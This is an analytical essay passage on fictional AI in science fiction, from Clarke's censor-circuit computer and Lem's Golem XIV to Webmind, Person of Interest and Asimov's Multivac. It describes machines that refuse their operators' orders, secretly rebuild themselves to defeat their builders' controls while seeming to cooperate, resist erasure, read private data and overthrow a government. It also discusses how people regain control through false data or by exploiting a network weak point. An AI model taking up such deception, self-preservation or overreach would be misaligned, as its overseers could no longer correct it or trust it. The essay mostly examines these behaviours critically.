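"The Pacifist" is a comic story, told in a London pub, about Karl, a computer that an engineer designs for the armed forces. The engineer has always been too busy with technical problems to think about what his work is for, but he starts to think about it while planning Karl. In the passage Ascher quotes, the engineer adds a censor circuit that makes Karl examine every problem before solving it. Karl solves problems in pure mathematics properly but answers military ones with insults.

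The refusal is the designer's, although Clarke makes it sound like Karl's own by writing that the designer gave Karl "the power of discrimination". Karl judges what kind of problem it has, but it never considers whether military problems deserve an insult. If the designer had wired the circuit the other way round, Karl would presumably have planned battles and insulted mathematicians. Most of the refusals that companies deliberately train into today's AI models are likewise the companies' own.

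But the designer can't foresee every question, and Karl has to apply his rule to all of them. The flight of an artillery shell is also a problem in mathematics. If a general submits only the equations, Karl must either solve them or guess what they are for. The engineers in "A Logic Named Joe" had similar trouble with a poison made from shoe polish.

The designer at least chose an honest way to refuse. A general who gets an insult knows he has no answer, whereas Villafranca, in "The Evitable Conflict", apparently got a wrong answer that looked right. The designer's decision to settle the matter alone and in secret is harder to defend. Someone with the opposite views could use the same kind of circuit to make a computer reject every plan for a ceasefire. The designer could have resigned, but the army would probably have hired somebody with fewer scruples. His method works only until another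 engineer finds the circuit and removes it.

### The programme that produced Golem XIV

In *Imaginary Magnitude*, Lem presents Golem's story as a set of documents from the 2020s. Irving Creve, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives the history, and a defender of the Pentagon replies. A page of instructions for visitors follows, and then Golem's lectures.

In the 1980s, General Stewart Eagleton proposes a "sole strategist", a computer that would study economic, military, political and social data and keep the United States supreme on Earth and as far as the Moon. A new government board receives $19 billion for the project in its first year. Soon after 2000, engineers stop designing each model. Instead, the federal computer network breeds new designs at night, when few people are using it, and produces 65 generations in about ten years.

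The board wants a machine that can think freely but will never betray the country. Its engineers build loyalty into it as something like an instinct, rather than teaching it ethics the way people learn them. The machine must serve the national interest, respect the Constitution and follow the President's decisions. The engineers expect this loyalty to be as permanent as people's sexual urges, which, unlike opinions, can't be willed away.

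Professor Eldon Patch warns a conference that such a computer may cross an "axiological threshold", after which it can question every value its makers gave it. If it can't oppose a command directly, it can find a way round the command. Officials mock him, and his paper is far less popular than a best-seller predicting that the strategist will enslave humanity, perhaps in a secret agreement with a Russian computer. This prediction is roughly the plot of *Colossus*, but it never comes true in Lem's history. In 2019 a computer with "unimpeachable morals" reassures people by passing every test of its loyalty, though tests on a machine below Patch's threshold can't show how a machine above it will behave.

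The later machines in the programme have very different careers.

| Machine | What it does | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Golem VI | Commands the Atlantic alliance's manoeuvres in 2020 and beats the best West Point graduates | The Pentagon wants something better |
| Golem XII | Refuses to work with a general after measuring his intelligence, then insults three members of a Senate commission | The government dismantles it |
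| Golem XIV | Announces that it has no interest in Pentagon doctrine or America's position in the world | The Pentagon lends it to MIT for ever |
| Honest Annie | Stops responding to anyone after nine months of education | It goes to MIT with Golem XIV |
| Supermaster | Declares that universal disarmament is the best guarantee of peace | It is dismantled or badly damaged |

Honest Annie ("Annie" is short for "annihilator") was supposed to surpass all the Golems. When it goes silent, the authorities suspect its builders of sabotage and plan an FBI inquiry, but the story leaks to the press. Somebody in the Pentagon sends soldiers to dismantle Annie and Golem XIV, but the guards refuse to let them. A court eventually finds that there was no sabotage and that the machines' behaviour was an inevitable result of their evolution. Creve calculates that the country has spent $276 billion on "a set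 of luminal philosophers", luminal because they run on light.

Soviet progress was the reason for much of this spending, but the Soviet Union says throughout that it isn't building any such machines. American intelligence finds no sign of them and takes this as proof of excellent Soviet secrecy.

Creve's account makes Golem XIV's refusal sound entirely peaceful, but the Pentagon's defender points out that Golem had been secretly rebuilding itself while its builders thought they were in charge. When a congressional committee asked about this, Golem compared itself to Daedalus, who never told King Minos what feathers and wax could do. By the time it refused to plan a nuclear attack, it had already defeated its builders' means of control. Creve thinks trying to enslave Golem was much worse than deceiving the people who tried. The defender replies that anyone who built such a machine without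 trying to control it would have been mad. He is surely right about that, whatever one thinks of the purpose.

### Golem's reasons

Golem's first lecture, about humanity, begins with evolution. In Golem's account, living things exist to pass on their genetic code, and natural selection favors nothing else. The brain started as a way to supervise a complicated body and keep it working for this purpose. The instinct for self-preservation therefore came before intelligence, which developed to serve it.

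In a later lecture, the forty-third, Golem discusses itself and argues that intelligence can exist without that instinct. In its account, love, pleasure and pain are means by which evolution controls behavior. Golem has no body and no biological ancestry, so it doesn't feel love, and it says it doesn't want to. It also denies being a person, but it adopts a personality when it talks to people because they understand it better that way.

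Golem holds that real intelligence must be able to question its own basis. Its builders prepared for a reasoning being that they could restrain, and Golem says it escaped their control because it was a different kind of being. It has neither their loyalties nor any animal drives, so it has no reason to care which country dominates the others. It tells its audience that people have secretly looked forward to a titanic struggle with a machine, and that their fear of its tyranny hides a wish to be rid of freedom. If they smash the machine, it "will not even defend itself".

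Golem does have curiosity. It believes that minds form a ladder, on which it stands a few rungs above people, with room for others above it. A mind can't explain the things that matter most to it to a mind far below. People can therefore accept discoveries they don't understand and remain children for ever, enlarge their minds until they are no longer human, or stay as they are and stagnate. Golem expects them to enlarge their minds but doesn't press them to do it. Golem may be in a similar position relative to Annie, the only being that seems to impress it. Its attempts to communicate with Annie leave it disappointed.

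Golem eventually loses most of its reason to keep talking. After six years at MIT, it mentions its "approaching departure" and says it has considered breaking off in the middle of a word. An afterword set in 2047 reports that Creve hoped to add Golem's answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, but Golem stopped communicating and nobody knows why. A 1984 review, reprinted in Lem.pl's *Golem XIV and the talking bacteria*, calls this suicide but concedes that Lem denies it. Annie's example suggests instead that a silent machine may still be thinking. Lem published the opening documents in 1973, but the afterword first appeared in August 1981, according to Telltale Books' *Afterword (Golem XIV)*.

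### Samantha says goodbye

Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) has a similar ending but a much warmer machine. Theodore Twombly, who writes personal letters for strangers in a future Los Angeles, buys an operating system that calls itself Samantha. It reads his e-mail, organises his life and sends a selection of his letters to a publisher without asking him. The two fall in love. Theodore later learns that Samantha is talking to 8,316 other people at the same time and is in love with 641 of them.

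In *Her*, Samantha and the other operating systems improve themselves until they no longer need matter to run on, and then they leave together. Samantha tells Theodore that being with him is like reading a book she deeply loves, but the words have drifted so far apart that she now lives in the endless spaces between them. Unlike Golem, which cares about nobody, she still loves Theodore when she leaves, so a machine can outgrow people without being indifferent to them.

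No government in the film tries to stop the operating systems, and nobody seems to depend on them for anything more vital than company. But Theodore still panics when Samantha is unavailable for a few minutes during an upgrade. In a society as dependent on its machines as the one in Leinster's story, a departure like hers could do as much damage as an attack.

### Does greater intelligence bring indifference to power?

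Creve assures his readers that machines like Golem pose no danger to humanity because they have no interest in power. He combines a plausible idea, that a machine without an evolutionary past has no instinct to dominate, with a much more doubtful one, that a sufficiently intelligent mind sees through human power struggles and loses interest in them.

Lem's history credits the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann with the idea of a computer that programs itself. The real Wiener and von Neumann were among the cleverest people of their time, but their intelligence didn't lead them to the same view of war. In 1946 Wiener refused to give a missile researcher a copy of one of his wartime papers, and said he would publish nothing more that militarists could misuse. Von Neumann helped to design the atomic bomb, advised the government on missiles and favoured attacking the Soviet Union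 before it could attack the United States.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. One of his examples is a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Greater intelligence would help it count better but wouldn't give it a reason to stop.

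Bostrom also argues that most such machines would try to keep the goals they have. Suppose Golem XIV wants American supremacy and is considering whether to stop wanting it. It has to judge the change by its present goals, so it would reject the change, because a Golem that no longer cared about supremacy would do nothing to bring it about. On this view, it is unclear why Golem would cross Patch's threshold, since it would need some other goal to make crossing worthwhile.

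The main reply is that this idea of intelligence is too narrow. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a machine able to outwit humanity would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about which goals are worth having. A machine that could only find means to a fixed end would lack this ability, which ordinary people have. Some philosophers go further and hold that there are moral truths any fully rational mind would discover and act on.

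This reply shows that a clever machine could examine its goals, but not that it would give them up, because it could understand an argument without being moved by it. Many people understand the case against eating meat and still eat it. Bostrom gives a similar answer to believers in moral truth. Even if a fully rational being would have to be good, a machine might plan just as well without being rational in that sense.

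But Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, and it is little help in predicting what a particular programme will produce. Lem's engineers gave Golem several loyalties at once. If the President orders something unconstitutional, a machine that must obey both him and the Constitution has to give up one of those loyalties, and the more carefully it thinks, the more such conflicts it will find. Golem could have lost its original goals in this way without discovering any truth about war. That would have left it with its curiosity, which nobody seems to have planned, but another machine might have been left with something worse.

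Even if Lem is right about most intelligent machines, a determined government could keep building until it found an exception. Suppose that 90% of machines above the threshold refuse to serve, and that the Pentagon scraps each one that refuses and builds another. The chance that at least one doesn't refuse is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%, after seven attempts, and about 88% after twenty. Some machines that don't refuse might only be pretending to cooperate, as Golem XIV did while it was rebuilding itself.

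An indifferent machine can still be dangerous. An engineer who doesn't care which of two villages owns a valley may still flood it to make a reservoir. Golem needs electricity and a building, and it thinks it may be possible to alter physics to allow for greater minds. It promises to harm nobody and says it feels kindly towards people. Creve's confidence is based on what Golem chooses to tell him, and people can't check whether it's true or stop Golem if it changes its mind.

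## The machine that sides with citizens against the state

Golem XIV says it feels kindly towards people, but it never takes up anybody's cause. The computer in Robert A. Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), Webmind in the trilogy that Robert J. Sawyer began with *Wake* (2009), and the Machine in the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) all take up people's causes. Their stories share much the same plot, in which a machine with access to everyone's messages befriends one person or a few, and a government tries to control or destroy it.

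These machines know roughly as much as Colossus and are nearly as hard to switch off. Readers usually take their side anyway, partly because the machines are kind and readers get to know them as a friend would.

### Mike and the lunar revolution

Heinlein's Moon is a penal colony in 2075. Three million people live there in underground cities, and an Authority controlled from Earth makes them sell their grain at prices it sets. To save money, the Authority keeps giving its one big computer extra jobs, including running the telephones, the air supply and the payroll, and aiming the catapult that throws grain to Earth. Eventually the computer becomes conscious. The only person who notices is its repair technician, Manuel O'Kelly-Davis, who names it Mike.

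Mike is lonely and likes practical jokes, such as printing a janitor a pay cheque for an absurd sum. He has no strong political opinions, and joins the revolution mostly because planning it is fun and Manuel and his friends are better company than the Authority's staff. He calculates that there will be food riots in seven years if the grain shipments continue, and gives the rebels one chance in seven of winning.

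Mike is an all-knowing machine that can keep secrets. He stores the rebels' plans in his memory, where the Authority's staff never find them, although they use the same computer every day. The Authority's head of security also keeps his files there, including the names of his informers, and Mike reads them to the rebels. The Authority protected its files from people but never considered that the computer might take sides.

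Mike keeps secrets from the colonists too. The rebels need a leader whom nobody can arrest, so Mike invents one called Adam Selene and supplies his voice on the telephone and later his face on video. The colonists follow Selene without learning that he is a computer. When Selene can no longer avoid appearing in person, the rebels announce that he has died in the fighting. Hiding Mike during the war is easy to defend, since the Authority would have switched him off, but it's harder to justify hiding who led the colonists once they have won their freedom.

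Mike wins the war by using the catapult to throw loads of rock at Earth, where they land with the force of nuclear bombs. The rebels announce the targets beforehand and mostly choose empty land, but some people go to watch and are killed. Colossus uses much the same method in a novel of the same year, but Mike takes orders from his friends and wants only their company for himself.

After Earth bombs the Moon in return, Mike stops talking. The telephones still work, but Mike doesn't answer Manuel's calls, and Manuel never finds out why. The silence is sad, but it also lets Heinlein avoid the question of what rebels who want as little government as possible should do with a computer that hears every telephone call and can destroy cities.

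### Webmind and Caitlin

Webmind begins by accident. According to Logos Con Carne's *Sawyer* (2022), a review of all three novels, faulty software has filled the internet with packets (the small units in which data travels) that never expire. Each packet flips between two states as it moves from one part of the network to the next. Together, billions of them form a cellular automaton, a pattern of simple cells that can carry out a calculation, and this one produces a mind.

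Caitlin Decter, a blind teenager in Ontario, has an implant that corrects the signals from her left eye and sends a copy to a laboratory in Tokyo. Webmind intercepts the copy and learns to see and read as she does. Caitlin introduces it to Wikipedia and to a large library of old books, so its first messages are full of old-fashioned words like "hitherto".

In the second novel, Sawyer's *Watch* (2010), Webmind becomes curious about Caitlin and reads everything she has ever posted. It also looks through old versions of her father's Wikipedia entry and finds a deleted sentence suggesting that caring for a disabled child had damaged his career. Someone in the Decters' house deleted it, and Webmind infers that it was Caitlin. The inference uses only public information but reveals something quite personal. Caitlin's e-mail is password-protected, which Webmind finds "nettlesome", and it decides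 to do something about it.

The next morning, on Caitlin's sixteenth birthday, Webmind gives her a scanned newspaper article that no search engine has indexed. In it her father, who is autistic and has never told her he loves her, tells a reporter that her birth was the greatest moment of his life. Caitlin is overjoyed. Webmind found the article through the same curiosity that made it want to open her mail, and soon afterwards it asks her mother why her first marriage failed.

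Sawyer's Webmind has access to everything, but at first it can look at only one website at a time. It teaches itself to open two together, then three, then ten more, and the facts get so mixed up that it starts thinking about pandas that practise civil disobedience. Then it loses all sense of being anyone, and taking in so much at once nearly destroys it.

### The agency that wants to kill it

The American government is also watching Caitlin. WATCH, a unit of the National Security Agency, notices the strange traffic from her implant, decodes it and sees what she sees throughout the day. Its analysts read the lips of the people she looks at. One analyst remarks that copying her vision to Tokyo seems like an invasion of privacy, and his superior grunts at the irony.

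WATCH calls in Colonel Peyton Hume, an Air Force expert on AI. He reads a chat in which Caitlin's father tests Webmind with scrambled words and puns, which it can't understand, and concludes that it is only a clever chatbot. He changes his mind when an analyst suggests that nobody programmed it. A mind that emerged by itself falls under the Pandora protocol, which Hume helped to write. According to the protocol, such a mind may quickly outgrow all control, so if the government can't isolate it at once, "terminating the intelligence is the only safe option".

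Webmind then announces itself by e-mailing everyone in the world, and removes all spam from the internet as a goodwill gesture. This is useful but slightly alarming, because Webmind could delete any other message too. The agency tries to erase Webmind, but Caitlin, her family and their friends help it defeat the attack, as Alex Hutchinson recounts in The Walrus in 2011.

In the last book, Sawyer's *Wonder* (2011), Webmind works on a cure for cancer and eases international tensions. Hume turns to criminal hackers for help. When they begin to disappear, he suspects Webmind of murdering them, but they are alive and working for it. Webmind uses them to remove the Chinese government, which earlier in the trilogy killed 10,000 peasants to contain an outbreak of bird flu and cut off the country's internet to keep out foreign opinion. Nobody dies in the takeover, and Chinese citizens are to govern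 themselves by voting online.

Webmind chose which government to remove and planned the removal in secret. Most readers will be glad to see that government go, but no country could have stopped Webmind from choosing a democracy instead. Webmind also goes further than the fugitive in Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider*, whose program only published secrets.

### Are Webmind's reasons good ones?

Webmind gives several reasons for being good to people, one of which is that it never went through evolution. According to The Walrus, it tells readers that human violence comes from struggles over territory and between predators and prey, and that Webmind emerged without any of this. This may explain why it isn't aggressive, but not why it is kind. Golem XIV didn't evolve either, and it is mostly indifferent. Colossus also shows that a machine can protect itself without an evolved instinct, and Webmind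 resists when the agency tries to erase it.

Its second reason is that it needs people. Webmind runs on cables, power stations and computers that people maintain, and a disaster that humanity could survive might kill it. Logos Con Carne adds that it has no creativity of its own and finds human creativity the only truly interesting thing in existence. The need for maintenance is a weak guarantee, because a few thousand obedient engineers could do the work, and Webmind might eventually build robots to replace them. Its interest in creativity is a stronger guarantee because it gives Webmind a reason to want many people who are free to surprise it, though it might still lose interest in those who never make anything.

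Webmind also believes that it has little to compete with people for. Information, unlike land, can be shared without the giver losing it. That is true of a poem or a proof, but a password or a plan of attack is valuable because other people don't have it. Webmind and governments also can't both have the final say over whether it keeps running.

Finally, Webmind promises to increase the "net happiness of the human race". The word "net" allows it to hurt some people if others gain more, as Asimov's Machines do. If killing the 10,000 peasants in China prevented even a 1 in 500 chance that the flu would kill 10 million people, it saved 20,000 lives on average. Hume uses this kind of reasoning when he tells the Secretary of State that the Chinese government did the right thing and that the United States should deal with Webmind in the same way. A machine that took Webmind's promise literally might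 agree with him about the peasants. Webmind avoids this conclusion by using its own judgement, so people have to rely on that judgement rather than on the promise.

Caitlin makes a more practical argument to her parents, that Webmind is far more likely to turn out kind if a family raises it than if soldiers and spies try to control it. She also insists on calling it "he", because she thinks "it" makes them nervous. Webmind does learn from her and like her, but that doesn't show that it cares about billions of strangers, and she has known it for only a few days.

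### Was Colonel Hume wrong?

Hume rightly argues that good behaviour proves very little. Suppose he starts with a 10% suspicion that Webmind is hostile. A friendly machine would chat politely and remove spam, but a hostile one might do the same 80% of the time while it gathered strength. This behaviour should lower his suspicion only to about 8%, which is still far too high if everyone's life depends on his being right.

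Hume's solution is less convincing than his diagnosis. Killing Webmind is the safe option only if the attempt succeeds, and he admits the internet has no single off switch. Suppose a failed attack would turn a friendly Webmind hostile 10% of the time. The chance that a surviving Webmind is hostile would then rise from about 8% to about 17%. On these figures, an attack makes the world safer only if it has a better than even chance of working. When Hume first asks for one, WATCH doesn't know what to target.

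Hutchinson, a former scientist at an NSA laboratory, complains in The Walrus that the first two books treat Hume unfairly. People who aren't militarists can also find the Pandora protocol persuasive. He thinks *Wonder* makes up for this because Hume starts to sound more reasonable and the outcome could have gone either way. Hutchinson points out that the novelist himself argued in a newspaper in 2000 that machines cleverer than people were too dangerous to build.

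By 2009 Sawyer's emphasis was on how science fiction writers had taught people that computers are evil, starting with HAL in 1968. He blamed them for this in comments to the Ottawa Citizen, according to Gizmodo's *Computers Smarter Than Humans Are Inevitable This Century, Says Sawyer*. He exaggerates a little, since Mike had already helped to free the Moon in 1966. He may not have changed his mind, because a superintelligent machine can be too dangerous to build and still turn out friendly.

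### *Person of Interest* and the single number

In *Person of Interest*, the machine is designed to limit what the government can learn from it. After the attacks of September 2001, a programmer named Harold Finch builds the Machine, which monitors cameras, phone calls and email to find terrorists for the American government. He doesn't trust the government with this information, so the Machine gives its operators only the Social Security number of someone connected with a coming attack. The Machine also predicts ordinary murders, which the government considers irrelevant. Finch receives those numbers through a secret back door, and he and John Reese, a former CIA agent, try to save the people involved.

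The Machine gives officials only a nine-digit number, which has at most a billion possible values and so carries about 30 bits of information. A page of e-mail takes up around 16,000 bits. An official can't use the Machine to find out what a senator says to his doctor or who attended a protest.

Samaritan, a rival system that appears later in the series, has access to the same kinds of records but no such restriction.

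| | The Machine | Samaritan |
|---|---|---|
| What do its operators get? | One number at a time | Answers to whatever they ask |
| Can they look up a political opponent? | No | Yes |
| Can they find out why it chose somebody? | Not from the Machine | They can ask, but they have to trust the answer |
| Who works out what to do? | People, starting from the number | Increasingly Samaritan itself, which gives its operators orders |

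The Machine provides only a number, which doesn't show whether its owner is the killer or the victim, so Finch and Reese find out by following people, breaking into their homes and copying their phones. The design protects millions of people from the government, but leaves a few with no privacy from Finch.

The government's agents kill the people they believe to be terrorists without seeing the evidence. In one episode, an agent discovers that a man her team killed had been working for the government, and her superiors then try to kill her and her partner. Because agents are used to acting without evidence, they are easy to deceive. The accused person also cannot answer the charge, because it consists of a nine-digit number.

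In the worst case, the Machine produces the number of a congressman who is about to help Samaritan get access to the government's cameras and files. Finch's team first assumes that he needs protection, then that he is planning something, and finally that the Machine wants them to kill him, since the number could mean any of these. Finch refuses to murder him on a guess, and Samaritan goes on to take over.

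Finch's restrictions also don't fully work. He programs the Machine to erase its memories every night so that it won't develop a personality, but it sets up a company whose employees type the memories back in from printouts each day. His own back door breaks the rule that nobody gets special access. He uses it to save lives, but the government's operators would probably say the same about any access they wanted.

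### A search engine that likes cats

Naomi Kritzer's *Cat Pictures Please* (2015) tells the story on a much smaller scale. A search engine becomes conscious without its makers noticing. It knows where its users live, what colour their hair is and what pornography they like, and it wants to use this knowledge to help them, starting with people who post good pictures of cats. It looks for guidance in several religions' moral codes, but finds that their rules were written for beings with bodies and neighbours.

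The engine can't give orders or use missiles, so it changes what people see. It shows an unhappy woman advertisements for better jobs. It tries to steer a clergyman who is secretly meeting men towards a more honest life without exposing him. Some people take the hints. Others ignore them, which annoys the engine but shows that they are still free to do so.

No government appears in Kritzer's story, and its low stakes make the problem easy to see. None of these people knows that a machine has read their private messages and decided what is wrong with their lives. The woman thinks she found the job herself. If an employer or a political party paid for the same hints, she would have no way to tell the difference. Kritzer keeps the story funny by making the machine sincere, a bit vain and willing to work for cat pictures.

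### The objection about the kind watcher

These plots can make unchecked surveillance seem acceptable simply because the watcher is kind. The narration strengthens this effect. Many chapters of *Watch* open with Webmind's thoughts, and Kritzer's search engine narrates its whole story, so readers know that both mean well. Hume has only a chat transcript. He looks unreasonable partly because readers know Webmind's thoughts and he doesn't, but real citizens wouldn't know them either.

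Webmind is the clearest case, because it openly defends total surveillance. The Walrus quotes its answer to Orwell at the end of *Watch*: "It was the lack of observation that allowed genocides and hate crimes." The killings in China partly support this, since the government tried to control what its people heard about them. But Stalin's Soviet Union watched its citizens closely and killed huge numbers of them. Observation protects people mainly when it lets them see what the powerful are doing.

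The novelist seems to share some of Webmind's optimism. In *Privacy*, an essay on his website, he jokes that he signs the guest register at every tourist attraction in case he ever needs an alibi. *Review Excerpts*, his selection of reviews of *Wonder*, includes one in which the reviewer praises him for suggesting that people should embrace the benefits of a less private world instead of regretting it. Logos Con Carne compares kind surveillance to a parent watching over a child, and adds that this is a blessing only if the parent is wise and trustworthy. The comparison leaves out that children grow up and that a court can take them away from a bad parent.

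One defence of these stories is that somebody is already watching. The Authority can tap the Moon's telephones before Mike takes an interest in politics, and WATCH is looking through Caitlin's eye. Her only realistic choice is whether a friend watches her as well as the agency. That is a reason for her to welcome Webmind, but neither Webmind nor the agency is accountable to her.

*Person of Interest* provides a better reply. Its two machines, the Machine and Samaritan, have much the same cameras, and the people behind Samaritan also believe that they are improving the world. Citizens are protected from the Machine's operators because the operators can't get at the records, and this would protect them even if the operators were cruel. The reply is incomplete, because a cruel Machine could still send agents after anyone it chose. But the series at least gives viewers a reason to judge a watcher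 by what it allows people to do with its knowledge. Mike and Webmind have no comparable limit, so nobody would be safe if either had a worse character.

Sawyer imagined a stronger safeguard in his earlier novel *Hominids* (2002). The Neanderthals of a parallel Earth wear implants that record everything they do, but only the wearer or a court may open the archive where the recordings are kept. The recordings can give an innocent person an alibi without exposing their private life, provided that the courts are honest and the archive is secure. Webmind, by contrast, starts looking for a way into Caitlin's mail without asking her permission.

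## How people in the stories try to regain control

People who want to take back control from an all-knowing machine often can't reach its off switch or can't risk using it, so many tamper with its information or try to win its trust instead. In some stories, people act earlier, by testing a machine before they depend on it or by setting up a police force to stop machines from growing too clever.

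### False data

Anderson's *Sam Hall* (1953) is set in an American dictatorship that dominates the rest of the world after two more world wars. Its central file, a computer under the Rocky Mountains called Matilda, holds a spool of records for each of 300 million citizens. When a traveller checks into a hotel, a machine at the desk reads his identity card, and Matilda confirms that he is where he said he would be. William Stoddard's *Rising up against universal surveillance and the imperial state* compares the system to Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison in which one guard can watch every cell, but extended to a whole nation. It adds that the machine shows no hint of intelligence. Matilda never disobeys anyone, so it is the citizens who need to regain control from the government.

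Major Thornberg, the chief technician, is a loyal officer until the Security Police arrest his young relative Jimmy. Thornberg erases the family connection from Matilda to protect his own son's career. Then, to relieve his feelings, he invents a criminal named Sam Hall, after the murderer in an old song. He has to account for every day of Hall's life over the 25 years that Matilda has existed, so he gives him odd jobs and stays in cheap hotels that keep no registers of their own. Wartime bombing destroyed earlier records, so he doesn't have to invent those.

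After Jimmy dies in a prison camp, Thornberg puts Hall's thumbprint into the file on a murdered police sergeant, which frees a mechanic with four children. He also changes a bank robber's description to match Hall's. Soon the real underground starts using Hall's name, and it appears on walls from New York to San Diego.

This works because officials check people against the file but hardly ever check the file against anything else. An investigator named Sorensen points out how little sense the case makes. Nobody remembers Hall, no captured rebel has heard of him, and a man with no military training is carrying out precise attacks. The obvious explanation is that somebody has forged the record. Sorensen suggests instead that the rebels have learned to disguise their minds, which would make the government's hypnotic interrogations worthless. Thornberg, whom he asks to investigate, doctors the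 scientific data to support the theory. (Sorensen turns out to be a rebel himself, and invented the theory to frighten his superiors.)

When civil war breaks out, Thornberg starts falsifying records to incriminate senior officials. He adds a masked visitor to a surveillance report on the Undersecretary of Defense, who disappears from public life the next day. Security then investigates the Undersecretary's superior, the superior's brother and the brother's staff. Three officers confirm the alibi of one accused brigadier, and Central Records replies that no error is possible "except in information received". The error is in that information, but Security asks Central Records to trace it. When Security tries to arrest everyone at the brigadier's base, the base opens fire and he calls the rebels for help.

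Thornberg needs only a few forgeries because each suspect leads to others. Suppose Security checks 20 associates of every suspect and finds a suspicious gap in 4% of their files. Each suspect then produces 0.8 new ones on average, and one false accusation leads to about five suspects in all before the search dies out. Smaller gaps are common in a file that covers every day of everyone's life. If frightened officials start to worry about those too and the figure rises to 10%, each suspect produces two more, and after ten rounds there are 2,047 in all.

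The method is cruel because it works by getting innocent people arrested. Thornberg briefly feels sorry for the signalman who supposedly sent in the report on the masked visitor, knowing that Security will interrogate him and that nobody will believe his denials.

When the police come for him, he bluffs them with an ordinary ball, saying that if he lets go of it, Matilda will erase every record the government has. One policeman shoots his own leader to stop him from testing the claim. The rebels plan to copy the practical information the country needs, erase the rest and dynamite the building, but first they want Matilda's help to find certain people. Anderson leaves little doubt that they will keep their word, but a less scrupulous movement could go on using Matilda to find people.

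False data can also move power from a machine to a few experts without freeing anybody else. In "2066: Election Day", one of the stories Ascher surveyed, a computer tests volunteers for the presidency and picks the best. A group of men who know exactly how it works can fool it, so they decide in advance whom it will choose. In Asimov's "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), the falsifiers are officials, not rebels. One changed the data going into Multivac because he didn't trust the reports, and another changed the answers because he didn't trust the machine. Their leader ignored the answers and tossed a coin, though the public credits Multivac with the victory.

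### Withheld data

In Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960), officials try to control a computer by withholding information from it. In 2029 an organisation called Unity governs the Earth on the advice of the computer, Vulcan 3, and a movement called the Healers is rebelling against Unity. Jason Dill, Unity's managing director, controls what Vulcan 3 learns and keeps every mention of the Healers from it. He does so on the advice of its predecessor, Vulcan 2, which warns that Vulcan 3 would have the rebels killed.

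Vulcan 3 expects certain kinds of information and notices when they don't arrive, though Dill assumes it can't think about something it has never heard of. Suppose a world government normally receives three reports of unrest a month, at random intervals. The chance of receiving none for two months is e^−6, or about 1 in 400, so a machine that gets none has good reason to suspect its staff. A revolt also affects other records, because police need more fuel, factories fall behind, and officials die unexpectedly. Dill would have to remove all of this too, and each removal would make the remaining data look stranger.

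Dill would have done better to replace the missing reports with false ones, as Thornberg does for Sam Hall, whose invented record accounts for every day. But Dill's task would be harder. Thornberg only has to fool busy policemen, while Dill would have to invent a peaceful world detailed enough to stay consistent when a machine compares every detail with all the others.

Vulcan 3 infers that someone is hiding an enemy from it and secretly builds weapons to defend itself. At a meeting in Geneva, Dill is charged with treason for withholding the data, and he dies in the fighting that follows. Dill and another director, William Barris, might have worked together, but the secrecy leads them to suspect each other for much of the book. Barris eventually joins the Healers, and together they attack and destroy Vulcan 3.

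Dick makes the victory less purely human by having Vulcan 2 found the Healers, out of fear that Vulcan 3 would replace it. Vulcan 2 has also been managing Dill, who thinks he is using its advice to manage Vulcan 3.

A person can also withhold only his own record. The nameless hero of Roger Zelazny's *My Name Is Legion* (1976) helps create a computer network that will track everybody, but destroys his own data before the network starts up. This protects him better than Dill's silence protects the Healers, because one missing person barely changes a total. It doesn't protect anybody else, and if millions of people did the same, the gap would be easy to see.

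### Winning the machine's trust

*The Life and Times of Multivac* (Asimov, 1976), first published in a newspaper magazine in 1975, sets the conflict between people and machines several centuries in the future. Asimov explains in a preface that arguing it in present-day terms would bring in too many emotions and side issues. In the story, computers have saved the remnants of humanity from a series of catastrophes and merged into one, Multivac. Five million people live in comfort, but they need its permission to work or have children.

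In *The Life and Times of Multivac* (Creative Computing, 1976), Multivac has no single building that anyone could blow up. It is one mind divided among a hundred subsidiaries around the world, with nearly a million outlets where people can speak to it. A man named Simon Hines tries to smash one of the outlets and fails, though losing it would hardly have affected Multivac.

Ronald Bakst, who designs mathematical games, is with Hines during the attack and gives evidence against him. Multivac takes away Hines's right to work for two years. Bakst's former friends belong to a self-appointed Congress of fourteen people who want to be rid of Multivac, and they shun him as a traitor. His partner, Noreen, tells him that people now live "worthlessly". Multivac tolerates the Congress because it lets people say anything and only prevents them from acting.

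Bakst then asks Multivac for help with a problem in genetics. In Creative Computing, Multivac objects that a human cell has six billion genes with about 50 variations each, so the number of combinations is 50 to the power of six billion, which has about ten billion digits. (Real human cells have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, but 50 variations of each would still give a number with nearly 34,000 digits.) Bakst proposes considering only the more likely combinations, and says the results could help to breed a more contented humanity that would accept Multivac without question.

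The bait works because Multivac exists to make people happy and believes they would be happiest if they accepted its rule, so it neglects most of its other work to pursue the problem. It can't resist a chance to do its job better, though an offer of more power might not have tempted it. The plan is very risky, because if Multivac finds the answer before Bakst can act, he will have helped to make its rule permanent.

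He goes to Denver because he has worked out that the network has a fatal weak point there. Multivac guards this point with robots, but is distracted and trusts him. He pulls one joint apart, and Multivac shuts down for good. Fandom's *The Life and Times of Multivac* describes this as a cascading failure, in which each part that stops working overloads others.

Bakst claims to have proved that every network, however complicated, has such a weak point. Real networks can fail like this. In November 1965, a relay near Niagara Falls that engineers had set too low switched off a power line that could have carried more. This overloaded the lines beside it, and within minutes some 30 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity. But Bakst's claim is too strong. Suppose four lines share a load of 300 units, so each carries 75. If somebody cuts one, the other three must carry 100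 each. They will all fail if each can carry only 90, but they will survive if each can carry 110. Multivac designs its own improvements, and Asimov doesn't explain why it would put guards around the weak point instead of adding spare capacity.

While he works, Bakst explains all this to the fourteen members of the Congress, who are watching by video link. When it is over, he tells them they have their freedom, and none of them answers. In the last line, as printed in Creative Computing, he asks, "Isn't that what you want?"

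They may simply be shocked, since a minute earlier they thought he was a collaborator. But demanding freedom had been safe while they had no chance of getting it. Noreen had argued that people could run the farms, mines and factories with the robots' help and would get better with practice. The robots are still working when Multivac stops, which gives the survivors a better start than Leinster's townspeople would have had without the tank. But her theory is untested, and five million people who never heard about the plan will have to live with the result.

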